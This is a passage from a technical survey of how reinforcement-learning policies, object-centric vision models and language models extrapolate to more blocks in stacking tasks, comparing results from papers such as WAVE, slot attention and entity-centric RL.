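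More varied training largely removed the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that quite limited variation could be enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin after training with it only at the right-hand end. However, that agent kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information, so this was not a zero-shot test.

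The CoinRun agents had no goal input, but adding one helps only if the training goals distinguish the intended rule from other rules that would also work in training. If every training goal is a single tower, a policy can learn to follow the block order given in the goal but always build one tower, even when a new goal calls for several.

The distinction also affects which remedy to try. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a better model of its environment should make fewer incompetent mistakes but may pursue a wrong goal more effectively. In the two-tower example, better planning might only help the policy build the wrong tower faster. OGBench's success rates do not distinguish between the two failures. To tell them apart, a tester would also have to record where the cubes end up in failed episodes and check whether they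 keep forming the same wrong arrangement.

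## Do the remedies work when a robot has to move the blocks?

In the symbolic blocks world, move(b,c) always puts b on c. A robot arm needs many small motor commands to make the same move, and it may drop b, bump a neighbouring tower or topple the new tower as it withdraws the gripper. Researchers usually give the policy the exact position of every block, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. Most of the evidence comes from physics simulators in which blocks collide, slip and topple.

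Moving blocks is much harder for a policy that has to learn the movements itself than for one given a ready-made pick-and-place routine. With such a routine, only the order of the moves is left to decide, and Mattes and colleagues point out that conventional planners can then handle any number of objects.

### A tower of six, then one block more

In 2019, Li and colleagues trained what they believed was the first policy to stack six blocks without human demonstrations. Their graph network connects every pair of blocks and passes attention-weighted messages three times before each command to the arm. It receives 15 numbers per block, for position, orientation and velocity, along with a target position for each block. At every time step, the policy gets a point for each block within 5 cm (one block's width) of its target. With this reward alone, the robot learned to hold the top two blocks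 in its gripper instead of letting go, so the team added a penalty for keeping the hand near a finished tower.

They tried three training schedules:

- six blocks from the start;
- a random number of blocks, from one to six, in each episode;
- one block, then two, then ever taller towers, with a new block only after the policy had mastered the previous height.

Only the graph network trained with growing towers learned to stack six blocks. The same network failed on the other two schedules, and the MLP failed even with growing towers. Under the random schedule, most episodes ask for several blocks, which an untrained policy almost never stacks. Growing towers avoid this problem, but they help only if the network can reuse what it learned with fewer blocks. Even the graph network's performance dipped at many of the increases in block number, and it took longest to recover after the second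 block was added.

The table compares the result with a 2017 method that learned from human demonstrations and with a version of the graph network that ran only one round of messages.

| Blocks in the tower | Three rounds | One round | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 40% | 32% |

The policy took 30 million time steps to learn to stack six blocks, compared with 2.3 billion for the older method. If each block were equally likely to cause a failure, 93% success with four blocks would imply about 90% with six. The actual rate of 75% suggests that the upper blocks are harder to place, or that the tower is more likely to fall before the end.

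Without further training, a policy that had learned to stack N blocks could usually stack N + 1, but its success rate dropped sharply at N + 2. It did better with two or more extra blocks when the goal was several towers instead of one. Li and colleagues think this is because dividing the blocks between towers keeps each tower low and therefore more stable.

More training on towers sometimes made the policy worse at building pyramids. The policy trained on towers of up to four blocks did better on pyramids of five and six blocks than the policy trained on towers of up to six. Each block in a tower sits squarely on one other, but a block in a pyramid can rest on two, with its centre over the gap. The longer training may have made the policy too specialised in vertical stacking. Li and colleagues present these zero-shot results only as bar charts without numbers, so the size of the effect is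 uncertain.

Some failures have no equivalent in a symbolic blocks world. When the next block lay close to the base of the tower, the arm often moved back and forth without picking it up, perhaps because reaching for it risked toppling the tower. In other episodes, the arm knocked a block off the table and out of reach.

### Extra cubes that hardly interact

Two later experiments had more success with extra objects, but they also made the objects matter less to one another.

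Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, used a simulated robot with three fingers. It had to push or lift one particular cube to a target and could ignore the rest. In the main experiments, training always used three cubes. The network compares each object with the goal and adds up the results:

z = LayerNorm( f( Σ g(oᵢ, goal) ) )

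Here oᵢ describes a cube or a finger, g is a small MLP and f is a linear function. Layer normalisation rescales the result so its numbers keep the same average and spread however many terms are summed. A small MLP then turns z into a command. With nine cubes and three fingers, the network makes 12 comparisons, whereas a version that treats the goal as a thirteenth item and compares every pair makes 13² = 169.

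Performance did not clearly decline with up to nine extra cubes around the target cube. An attention network trained on the same task failed completely when the scene had more than two cubes beyond the usual three. It also did badly with fewer than three cubes, which should be easier. Mambelli and colleagues tried more than 550 settings for the attention network without meaningful improvement.

Normalisation contributed to the success, since replacing it with a simple average made performance decline as the number of cubes grew. It can't be the whole reason, because the attention network also ended in a sum followed by layer normalisation, yet its outputs shifted visibly as cubes were added. The relation networks' outputs stayed in much the same range.

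Extra cubes never added to the work in this test, which made it easier than building a tower in one important respect. Mambelli and colleagues argue that a robot could reach a larger goal by moving one cube after another, but they didn't test whether it would knock over the cubes it had already placed.

Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, gave every cube its own target. Their simplest network, called Deep Sets, groups each cube's state with its target and the state of the robot, and calculates

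action = ρ( Σ φ(robot, cubeᵢ, targetᵢ) )

where φ and ρ are small networks. The sum makes the policy permutation invariant. Zhou and colleagues proved that every task of this kind has an optimal policy with the same property. They also tested attention and graph networks, which let the cubes exchange information before the sum.

These policies were trained to push three cubes and tested with one to six. In most cases, they did about as well as a hand-written controller that used a separately trained policy to push one cube at a time. The MLP never learned to push three cubes. It learned to flip three switches but failed completely with more than three, even though its input had spare slots for them. The paper reports that its policies did 50 times better than MLPs in these extrapolation tests, but the ratio is that large mostly because the MLPs scored close to zero.

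In the main pushing tests, however, the cubes could pass through one another. The gripper could still knock a cube out of place, but otherwise the task amounted to several separate pushes. With collisions on, success rates fell by about 15%, and attention often did better than Deep Sets, which has no step that compares cubes. Making Deep Sets larger improved its results with three cubes but worsened them with five or six.

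Their evidence on new goals is stronger. They trained policies on two tasks, pushing two cubes and stacking one cube on another, then tested them on both in one episode. The robot had to push the lower cube into place before stacking the second on top. The attention and graph policies succeeded more than 60% of the time. The MLP succeeded 5% of the time, although it had averaged over 35% on each training task.

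All of these policies need a target for every object, so someone has to convert a goal such as on(a,b) into positions first.

### Wrapping a skill that moves one cube

Li and colleagues found that their network paid most attention to the block it was about to place and less to blocks further down the tower. In November 2026, Mattes and colleagues built this pattern of attention into a method called WAVE (Warping Actions and Views of an Expert).

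WAVE starts with a policy, called the skill, that has learned to bring a single cube to any position. The skill succeeds 97% of the time when only one cube is present. With only a script to choose the next cube, it completed 17% of stacking episodes with two cubes and none with three. It takes paths that run into the other cubes, and it never learned to let go of a cube.

WAVE leaves the skill's weights unchanged and trains two further policies around it. At each time step, it works as follows:

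1. A selection policy picks one cube that is not yet in place, and normally sticks with it until it is.
2. The program describes the scene to the skill as if that cube were the only one.
3. A warping policy reads where the other cubes are in relation to the selected cube, its goal and the robot.
4. The warping policy edits the description before the skill reads it.
5. The skill chooses a command, which the warping policy can also edit before it reaches the motors.

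The selection policy mainly compares the expected travel for each cube. If the gripper is a distance d from the cube, each attempt at placing it covers a distance ℓ, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected travel is d + ℓ/p, because placing the cube takes 1/p attempts on average. If cube a is 0.5 m away, with ℓ = 1 m and p = 0.9, its expected travel is about 1.6 m. Cube b is 0.3 m away, with ℓ = 0.8 m, but the cube that should support it is missing, so p is 0.1 and the expected travel is 8.3 m. The policy therefore picks a. It learns to estimate p from the outcomes of past attempts, so nobody has to program the order of construction. A learned bonus can also change the order of cubes with similar expected travel.

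The warping policy changes each number z in the skill's input or output to mz + o. With m = 1 and o = 0, nothing changes. Suppose the goal is at x = 1.00 metres and a tower stands in the way. With an offset of 0.15 on the goal, the skill moves the arm toward x = 1.15 metres, and the offset can return to zero once the arm is past the tower. With m = 0, the policy replaces the number with o. It can do this to the gripper command to release a cube, which the skill would never do by itself. In total, the policy can edit 47 inputs and 8 outputs.

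Mattes and colleagues tested which edits are necessary by training versions of their method that could edit only the inputs or only the outputs. For towers of three, editing only the inputs worked almost as well as the full method, with an average success of 81% beyond the training range compared with 82%. Editing only the outputs averaged 22%. For pyramids, the full method averaged 47%, while input edits alone averaged 7% and output edits alone 15%. Cubes in a pyramid depend on one another more, so the way the gripper releases each cube matters more.

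Both new policies use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on which cubes are in place. Their edits begin close to zero, so training starts from a policy that can already move a cube, which avoids much of the exploration problem.

The skill always takes one cube as input, and the warping policy's input also has a fixed size. A small network scores each of the other cubes, and WAVE keeps the minimum of each score across those cubes, so adding a distant thirtieth cube usually changes nothing. The best way to summarize the scores depends on the task. Beyond the training range, success on towers of three averaged 82% with the minimum, 64% with attention and 55% with the mean. On pyramids, attention was best at 66%, and the other two averaged 47%.

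### Thirty cubes on a gantry, ten on an arm

The main tests used a simulated gantry, a frame that moves a gripper along three axes, with cubes 16 cm wide. The maximum in training was six to nine cubes, depending on the structure. The table shows whole-task success in 60 episodes at each size, 20 for each of three trained versions.

| Structure | Most cubes in training | 10 cubes | 15 cubes | 20 cubes | 30 cubes |
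|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of three | 7 | 98% | 92% | 95% | 48% |
| Towers of six | 7 | 100% | 72% | 13% | 0% |
| Line | 6 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Square | 9 | 97% | 97% | 85% | 55% |
| Wall, two cubes high | 8 | 93% | 85% | 67% | 38% |
| Pyramid | 6 | 90% | 60% | 35% | 8% |

The results depend heavily on how the extra cubes are arranged. Thirty cubes in towers of three make ten towers, none taller than those in training. A longer line also repeats the same local arrangement. Adding cubes to a pyramid makes it taller, and each new layer depends on more cubes below it. This agrees with what Yehudai and colleagues found, that the number of nodes matters less than whether their surroundings resemble those seen in training.

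The towers of six also tested something closer to a new structure. The policies trained with at most seven cubes, enough for one full tower and the base of a second, so they had never stacked a cube on a second tower's base. They still built second towers up to five cubes high, with at least 97% success for up to 11 cubes in total. Success fell to 85% with 12 cubes, when the second tower needed its sixth, and was zero from 24 cubes on because towers kept toppling.

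The 95% success rate for twenty cubes in towers of three is probably too high. When Mattes and colleagues ran the same policies again on 192 episodes per size, the policies succeeded 81% of the time with twenty cubes and 45% with thirty. The larger sample is more reliable, though 81% is still a strong result at nearly three times the training range.

Their definition of success is also lenient, because an episode ends as soon as every cube is in place, even if the last one is still in the gripper. When a script then opened the gripper and checked again two seconds later, success in the larger sample fell from 81% to 73% with twenty cubes and from 45% to 38% with thirty. The drop was largest for towers of six, where success with fifteen cubes fell from 86% to 41%. Some of this loss comes from the script, which spoiled about one episode in ten even with a single cube.

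WAVE did much worse on a simulated Panda, a jointed arm, with 4 cm cubes. Using a gripper, it succeeded on towers of three 75% of the time with six cubes, which was within the training range, and 37% of the time with ten. With six cubes, its success rate was 22% for pyramids and 5% for walls. Mattes and colleagues suspect that the bulky arm knocks over neighbouring cubes. A version that pushed cubes along the table did better, completing lines of 20 cubes in 62% of episodes after training with up to nine.

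They also ran a policy trained in simulation on a physical Panda, with cameras tracking markers on the cubes. The task was to build a tower of three beside a tower of two, with the two bottom cubes already in place. All five cubes reached their goals in eight of ten runs, but the robot also let go of the last cube and left both towers standing in only five. Training episodes had ended before that release, so the policy had never learned it.

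### Counting placements and knockdowns

For towers of three cubes, Mattes and colleagues measured the results of each attempt, the period in which the robot works on one cube. The probability p is the share of attempts that put the selected cube in place, and λ is the average number of cubes already in place that an attempt knocks out of position. The difference, ρ = p − λ, is the average net progress per attempt.

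If each attempt makes an average of at least ρ cubes of progress, whatever happened before it, then N cubes take at most N/ρ attempts on average. An attempt lasts about 2.3 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds per cube, which allows about 8.7 attempts per cube.

| Cubes | Placed per attempt (p) | Knocked off (λ) | Net progress (ρ) | Attempts needed | Attempts available | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
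| 3 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 5 | 26 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 13 | 61 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 27 | 87 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 100 | 174 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 273 | 261 | 41% |

The robot places its selected cube almost as reliably with thirty cubes as with three. Its success rate falls because it disturbs the other cubes nearly four times as much. With thirty cubes, it needs about 270 attempts but has time for only about 260, which would explain why fewer than half of the episodes succeed. The robot had an average of 26.8 of the 30 cubes in place at its best point in an episode, but it knocked cubes out of place 126 times per episode.

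Running out of time explains only some of the failures. Tripling the time limit gives the robot time for about 780 attempts, but success with thirty cubes rises only from 48% to 67%. Some episodes fail because a cube leaves the workspace. Progress probably also slows towards the end, when more finished towers are in the way. An average over the whole episode doesn't show this slowdown, and the formula holds only if progress stays at or above ρ throughout.

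The measure is also slightly circular. The robot can't gain more than 30 cubes in an episode, so any episode that uses all 260 attempts has a net progress of at most 30/260, or 0.115. The low value at thirty cubes is therefore partly a result of running out of attempts as well as a cause of it. The measure helps identify what goes wrong, but it can't predict success with forty cubes.

These policies trained with up to ten cubes. For pyramids, their success rate fell from 93% with ten cubes to 19% with twenty, and net progress fell from 0.25 to −0.01. The negative value means that, on average, attempts with twenty cubes undid slightly more than they achieved.

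### Which comparisons test extrapolation?

Mattes and colleagues compared WAVE with ten other methods on lines and towers of three. The ten included retraining the skill on several cubes, giving it intermediate goals, and training attention networks that read every cube. Nine of them completed at most 2% of episodes with six cubes, which was within their training range, and no episodes with more cubes. This shows that they learn much more slowly than WAVE, given the same amount of training on the multi-cube task. Because they never learned to arrange six cubes, the comparison can't show how well they would extrapolate to thirty, as Mattes and colleagues acknowledge.

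Even that conclusion depends on the training schedule. The methods were trained on a mixture of cube counts from the start, much like the random schedule that had failed for Li and colleagues' graph network, which learned to stack six blocks once the towers grew gradually. A gradual schedule might therefore have helped some of the nine succeed, particularly the attention networks.

The tenth method did learn to handle the numbers of blocks it was trained on. It was a version of WAVE in which the warping policy had to choose its input edits at the start of an episode and keep them until the end. The table shows its success on towers of three.

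| Cubes | WAVE | Fixed input edits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 8% |
| 30 | 48% | 0% |

This is the most informative of the ten comparisons. The two versions differ by 10 percentage points within the training range and by 87 with twenty cubes, so constantly adjusting to the surrounding cubes matters most when there are many.

The order in which the robot moves the cubes also matters, but choosing a good order doesn't always require a learned policy. When the robot chose at random among the cubes whose goals were ready, it never completed a pyramid or a set of towers with five or more cubes. When it took the nearest of those cubes, it matched the learned selection policy on towers. On squares of thirty cubes, this nearest-cube rule reached 95%, compared with 55% for the learned policy. The learned policy did better on pyramids, where it averaged 47% against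 19%. It also had to work out which goals were ready, whereas that information was supplied to the rule.

Comparisons with other published methods are much weaker evidence. Mattes and colleagues say that WAVE handles two to five times as many objects as earlier methods that learn the movements themselves, but no one has tested WAVE and those methods on the same task. The closest earlier result is from Li and colleagues, who reached 75% with six blocks. With six cubes in towers of three, WAVE reaches 100% on the gantry but 75% on the Panda arm, which is more like Li and colleagues' robot. Two towers of three are also easier to keep standing than one tower of six. Li and colleagues required every block to be in place at the end of the episode, whereas WAVE's episodes end as soon as it succeeds. Some of WAVE's apparent lead must therefore come from the gantry and the scoring.

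### Taking a structure apart

Most of these experiments start with loose cubes on the table or floor, so the robot never has to dismantle one structure before building another, which is half of the blocks world problem. Sussman's anomaly, where c must come off a before the tower can be built, doesn't arise.

Mattes and colleagues trained WAVE further on episodes that began with a finished pyramid and in which the goal was a flat square. With six cubes, it succeeded in 87% of episodes, but it did this by knocking the pyramid over and collecting the cubes from the floor. They then trained it again, counting an episode as failed if a cube fell before the gripper had held it. Success fell from 92% with three cubes to 42% with six and 10% with ten. A likely reason is that the skill had learned to pick up only free-standing cubes, though they didn't test this.

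## What if the policy must find the objects in an image?

Nearly all the policies described so far receive a list of objects, either as atoms or as exact positions. Critics can object that producing this list may be the hardest part of the problem. A camera supplies only a grid of pixels, and sharing weights between blocks doesn't help until something divides the pixels into blocks. If that step merges two blocks into one entry, the policy can no longer represent on(a,b). If it splits one block in two, the policy receives five objects for a scene with four blocks.

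Object-centric methods learn, usually without labels, to turn an image into a set of vectors, ideally one for each object. These vectors are called slots in some methods and particles in others.

### Slots that compete for pixels

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced the most common slot method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Slot attention then divides the grid among K slots, each of which is a list of numbers:

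1. It draws each slot's starting numbers at random from one learned distribution.
2. It scores how well each slot matches each grid position.
3. At every position, it applies softmax across the slots, so that their shares of the position add up to 1.
4. It updates each slot with the average of the grid features, weighted by the slot's shares.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually for three rounds in total.

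A decoder draws a partial image from each slot and blends the results into one picture. In the version without labels, training rewards only an accurate copy of the original image, so the network gets no explicit definition of an object.

Suppose one slot scores 2 at a position on a red cube and another scores 0. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first slot gets most of the cube. If a third slot also scores 2, the first and third slots get 0.47 each and the second gets 0.06, so the cube is split mainly between two slots.

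All slots share weights and a starting distribution, so the number of slots, K, can change after training. Locatello and colleagues compared slot attention with an MLP that fills the slots in a fixed order. On scenes with up to six objects, slot attention scored 98.8 for grouping pixels by object, where 100 is perfect, and the MLP scored 60.4.

### When the number of slots is wrong

In *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) varied the number of slots in training and testing. They measured merging and splitting separately using pairs of pixels. Suppose two cubes cover 100 pixels each. If one slot takes both cubes, about half of the pixel pairs in that slot join different cubes, which lowers precision. If two slots each take half of one cube, about half of the pixel pairs within that cube are divided between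 the slots, which lowers recall.

Their main set of images needed about 11 slots.

| Slots in training | Slots in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 11 | More | Little change |
| About 11 | Fewer | Objects merge |
| Far too many | About 11 | Objects split |
| Far too few | About 11 | Some objects merge and others split |

A bad choice of slot number in training therefore can't be fixed later, but a model trained with about the right number can handle extra slots. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest training on images with a known maximum number of objects, then adding slots for larger scenes. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Its model, which was trained with seven slots, got steadily worse with fewer but still did fairly well with up to twelve.

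*Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) attributes the splitting of one object across several slots to the training objective, which allows it as long as the reconstruction is accurate. The method starts with few slots and adds more where the reconstruction is worst. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) merges overlapping slots during training. *MetaSlot* (2025) removes duplicates by comparing slots with a stored set of typical objects, and *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) chooses the number of slots for each image.

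But a policy may not need a perfect division of the image into objects. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) tried 2 to 15 slots on simulated robot tasks. With 15 slots, only seven were distinct and the rest were near copies, but performance stayed stable because a later step selected the most informative slots.

### Particles with explicit positions

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated arm to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. To find the cubes, they used Deep Latent Particles, a method Daniel and Tamar had developed earlier.

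Each particle has two numbers for its position in the image, two for its size, one for depth, one for transparency and, in this experiment, four for appearance. The model picks out points in the image, encodes a small region around each and learns to redraw the image from these regions. It used 24 particles per image, so 240 numbers described the whole scene. Unneeded particles become transparent, so the scene can contain any number of objects up to 24.

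When Haramati and colleagues replaced the particles with ten slots, the policy did as well as before with one cube but almost never succeeded with two. Slot attention often put both cubes in one slot, even though others were free. The policy then learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, probably because it could infer only one position for the pair. The particles avoided this, apparently because there were many of them and each had only four numbers for appearance, too few to describe two cubes.

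The particle model also did poorly with unfamiliar objects. It represented a long block as several cubes. When the blocks were twice as long as the training cubes, success fell from 92% to 40%, though some of this drop may come from the way long blocks move when pushed. The model also mapped new colours to familiar ones, such as orange to yellow, so two different cubes could appear to have the same colour.

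### Three cubes in training, six in the test

The policy receives particles from two cameras, for both the current scene and the goal. It doesn't know which particles show the same cube, so it can't pair each cube with its target in advance, as Zhou and colleagues did with known positions. Instead, the network, called the Entity Interaction Transformer, works in four stages:

1. Self-attention lets the particles of the current scene exchange information.
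2. Cross-attention lets each of them read the goal particles.
3. Another round of self-attention combines the results.
4. A final attention layer reduces the set to one vector, which an MLP turns into a movement of the arm.

Training used reinforcement learning with hindsight relabelling. The reward came from the cubes' true positions, but the policy needed only images during the test.

A network that compressed each image into a single vector learned to push one cube but failed completely with two or more. Working from images, the entity transformer succeeded 92% of the time with three cubes, compared with 98% when it received exact positions. When the three goals were next to one another, it succeeded 71% of the time from images and 96% from exact positions. Having to find the objects therefore lowered success only slightly when the cubes were spread out, but much more when they had to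 end up close together, as they do in most structures.

Haramati and colleagues then tested a policy trained on three cubes, with colours drawn from six options, on one to six cubes.

| Cubes | All cubes at their goals | Average share of cubes at their goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 3 (training) | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 72% | 91% |
| 5 | 57% | 88% |
| 6 | 40% | 83% |

If each cube still had a 94% chance of reaching its goal, and the chances were independent, the policy would place all six cubes about 70% of the time. It actually did so 40% of the time, so it also became less reliable on each cube. This is still much better than the sudden failure of Jiang and Luo's MLP.

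Policies trained on more cubes coped better with an extra one. When a policy trained on one cube was given a second, it left the worst-placed cube about 15 times as far from its goal. By the same measure, a policy trained on two cubes did almost four times worse with a third, and one trained on three did only 1.5 times worse with a fourth. A policy trained on a single cube never has to learn how objects interfere with one another.

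The test demands less of the vision system than of the policy, because the particle model was trained on images with six cubes. In a further demonstration with twelve cubes, the policy received a goal image of three cubes in different colours and sorted the twelve into groups around the matching positions. This is impressive, but the paper shows it in pictures, without a success rate, and sorting takes less precision than moving each cube to its own target.

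A larger limitation is that the reward depends on true positions. When the reward came instead from comparing particles in the two images, success with three cubes fell from 92% to 58%. Haramati and colleagues attribute this to noise in the particles and to cubes hiding one another from the cameras.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper also proves a limit on how fast errors can grow as objects are added. The proof assumes that the optimal Q-value for N objects has the form

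Q(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sⱼ, a)

Here v depends on one object and the action. The weights wᵢⱼ come from comparing pairs of objects, and they add up to 1 for each i, so the value of a scene is a weighted average of values for single objects.

The learned network must have the same form. For every state with up to M objects, its Q-values must be within ε of the optimal ones and its weights within δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error for M + k objects is then at most

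3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) × δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount and k can be anything from 1 to M − 1. The bound grows linearly with the number of added objects.

For a policy trained on three cubes, the theorem covers at most five, so it doesn't apply to the six-cube test. The bound is also loose. With five objects and the experiments' discount of 0.98, it is 3ε + 850δ. If the weights are off by δ = 0.01, the Q-values could be wrong by 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 50, enough to reverse the choice between two actions.

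The real network has more layers than the formula allows, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The assumption is most plausible when the policy does much the same thing to each object, as in pushing cubes to separate targets. It is less plausible for a tower, where the value of moving one block can depend on every block below it. The theorem helps explain why attention could generalise, but it can't predict how well a particular policy will generalise.

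### Subgoals that move one cube at a time

*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) added subgoals to this kind of policy. The new version learned from recordings of three cubes and received no reward for partial progress. The robot had to pick up and place cubes as well as push them.

The subgoals come from a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible result remains. Here the result is a set of objects describing a state the robot might reach soon. As in SHARSA, the earlier method for eight cubes, the program generates several possible subgoals and uses a value function to choose one. It discards those that are too far away by the value function's estimate, then picks the one closest to the final goal. It chooses again after a fixed number of steps.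 If the current state is already closer to the final goal than the chosen subgoal is, the program gives the policy the final goal instead.

With exact positions, the subgoals required moving an average of 1.4 of the three cubes. When a network had to predict a single subgoal, that subgoal required moving nearly all three, probably because the network averaged several possible futures. Moving one cube is usually easier for the policy.

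The table shows success rates without further training on the new cube counts.

| Cubes | Exact positions, with subgoals | Exact positions, no subgoals | Images, with subgoals | Images, no subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 (training) | 82.5% | 51.5% | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 31.8% | 38.3% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 4.0% |
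| 6 | 25.7% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% |

Subgoals helped at every size, but success still fell as cubes were added. If six cubes were no harder than two separate three-cube tasks, the version with subgoals would succeed 68% of the time from exact positions and 41% from images. The actual rates were 26% and 9.5%.

Using images lowered performance by 2.5 percentage points with one cube and about 30 with five. In this experiment the particle model had also trained on only three cubes, so scenes with more cubes tested the vision system as well as the policy. The subgoals sometimes showed the same cube twice, once in its current position and once at its goal. The 9.5% can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2024, because the task, the reward and the training data were all harder.

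The experiment is also strong evidence for dividing images into objects. With three cubes, two methods that compressed the scene into a single vector succeeded 34% and 48% of the time when given exact positions, but never when given images.

### When ordinary image features do as well

Those single-vector methods are weak baselines, because modern image networks produce a separate feature vector for each small patch of the image. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison between 256 patch vectors from DINOv2, a widely used image network, and seven slots learned from the same vectors.

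The task was to answer questions about computer-generated scenes. The test objects combined familiar properties in new ways, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. The "easy" training sets contained many combinations, and the "hard" ones contained few. Either a small transformer or a larger one took the image features and the question as input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the new combinations for three sets of scenes.

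| Scenes and training set | Small model, patches | Small model, slots | Larger model, patches | Larger model, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

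Slots usually did better with the small model. With the larger one, ordinary features did better on all three easy sets and about equally well on the hard ones, but they needed more computation. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, ordinary features took 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots and three times as much to reach their final lead of 3.5 points. Slots also did better when there were fewer training images.

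Kapl and colleagues also gave a network the true properties of every object. After training on the hard CLEVRTex set, even this network struggled to reach 80% on new combinations, so finding the objects can't be the only difficulty. They didn't test control or larger numbers of objects, so the advantage they found for slots may not carry over to either.

### More objects in a world model

A world model is a network that predicts the result of each action, so that a policy can plan or practise with its predictions. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FIOC-WM, a world model that builds slots from pretrained image features and predicts which objects will affect one another. A high-level policy chooses the next interaction, such as the arm touching a kettle, and a low-level policy carries it out.

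FIOC-WM and three other methods were trained on three objects with a simulated robot, then tested on more objects. Two of those three, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, are world models that don't divide the scene into objects.

| Objects | FIOC-WM | Entity transformer | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (training) | 93% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 6 | 81% | 77% | 54% | 62% |
| 8 | 70% | 62% | 44% | 53% |

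The ordinary world models did slightly better than the two object-centric methods with three objects, but much worse with eight. This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps with extrapolation even when it brings no benefit in training. The entity transformer kept much of the advantage without explicitly predicting interactions.

FIOC-WM was given the number of objects, since its number of slots was always that number plus two. Its predictions of which objects interact also got worse with more objects. In a separate test with simple moving shapes, the error rose from 0.09 with three objects to 0.27 with nine, even when the model was trained on scenes with the same number of objects. A model trained on fewer objects had an error of 0.32 with ten, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the number of objects itself rather than from having more of them than in training.

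The paper also gave DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 pretrained image features on three tasks, without adding objects. DreamerV3 improved by two to four percentage points, while TD-MPC2 improved on one task and got worse on the other two. In a simulated kitchen, TD-MPC2 with its original input succeeded 83% of the time, about the same as FIOC-WM's 82%.

### Objects that change as the arm approaches

A good reconstruction of the image doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model from particles and compared it with DreamerV3 on lifting a cube. The particle model reconstructed images at least as well as DreamerV3 by one of two measures, and it predicted future frames about equally well. But its policies earned less reward. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

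To look for the cause, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm made contact with an object. The numbers for the object's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, when only the arm was moving. A policy that relies on these numbers would get false information about the object just when it needs precision. Every pick-up and placement in blocks world involves such contact.

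The evidence for this explanation is limited. The study used only two training runs per method, and it showed that the shifts occurred near contact but not that they caused the failures. Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each object's numbers alongside the latest values, which would smooth out brief disturbances, but they haven't tested this.

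## How do large language models cope with hundreds of blocks?

Nobody trains a large language model for blocks world alone. The model receives the rules and the instance as text and outputs a complete plan. It gets no feedback after each move, so unlike the policies described so far, it can't detect a mistake and undo it. Its training text probably includes many blocks world problems and their solutions, but nobody outside the company that built it knows its training range. It is therefore hard to call a test with 400 blocks extrapolation in the sense used for a policy trained on four.

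The rules usually come in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. The version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. Stacking a on b, for example, requires that the hand is holding a and b is clear. With these actions, the three-move solution to Sussman's anomaly takes six steps: unstack c from a, put down c, pick up b, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b.

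Most of the models that do well are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This working often runs to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model can use it to keep track of where each block is.

### Five blocks, then thirty

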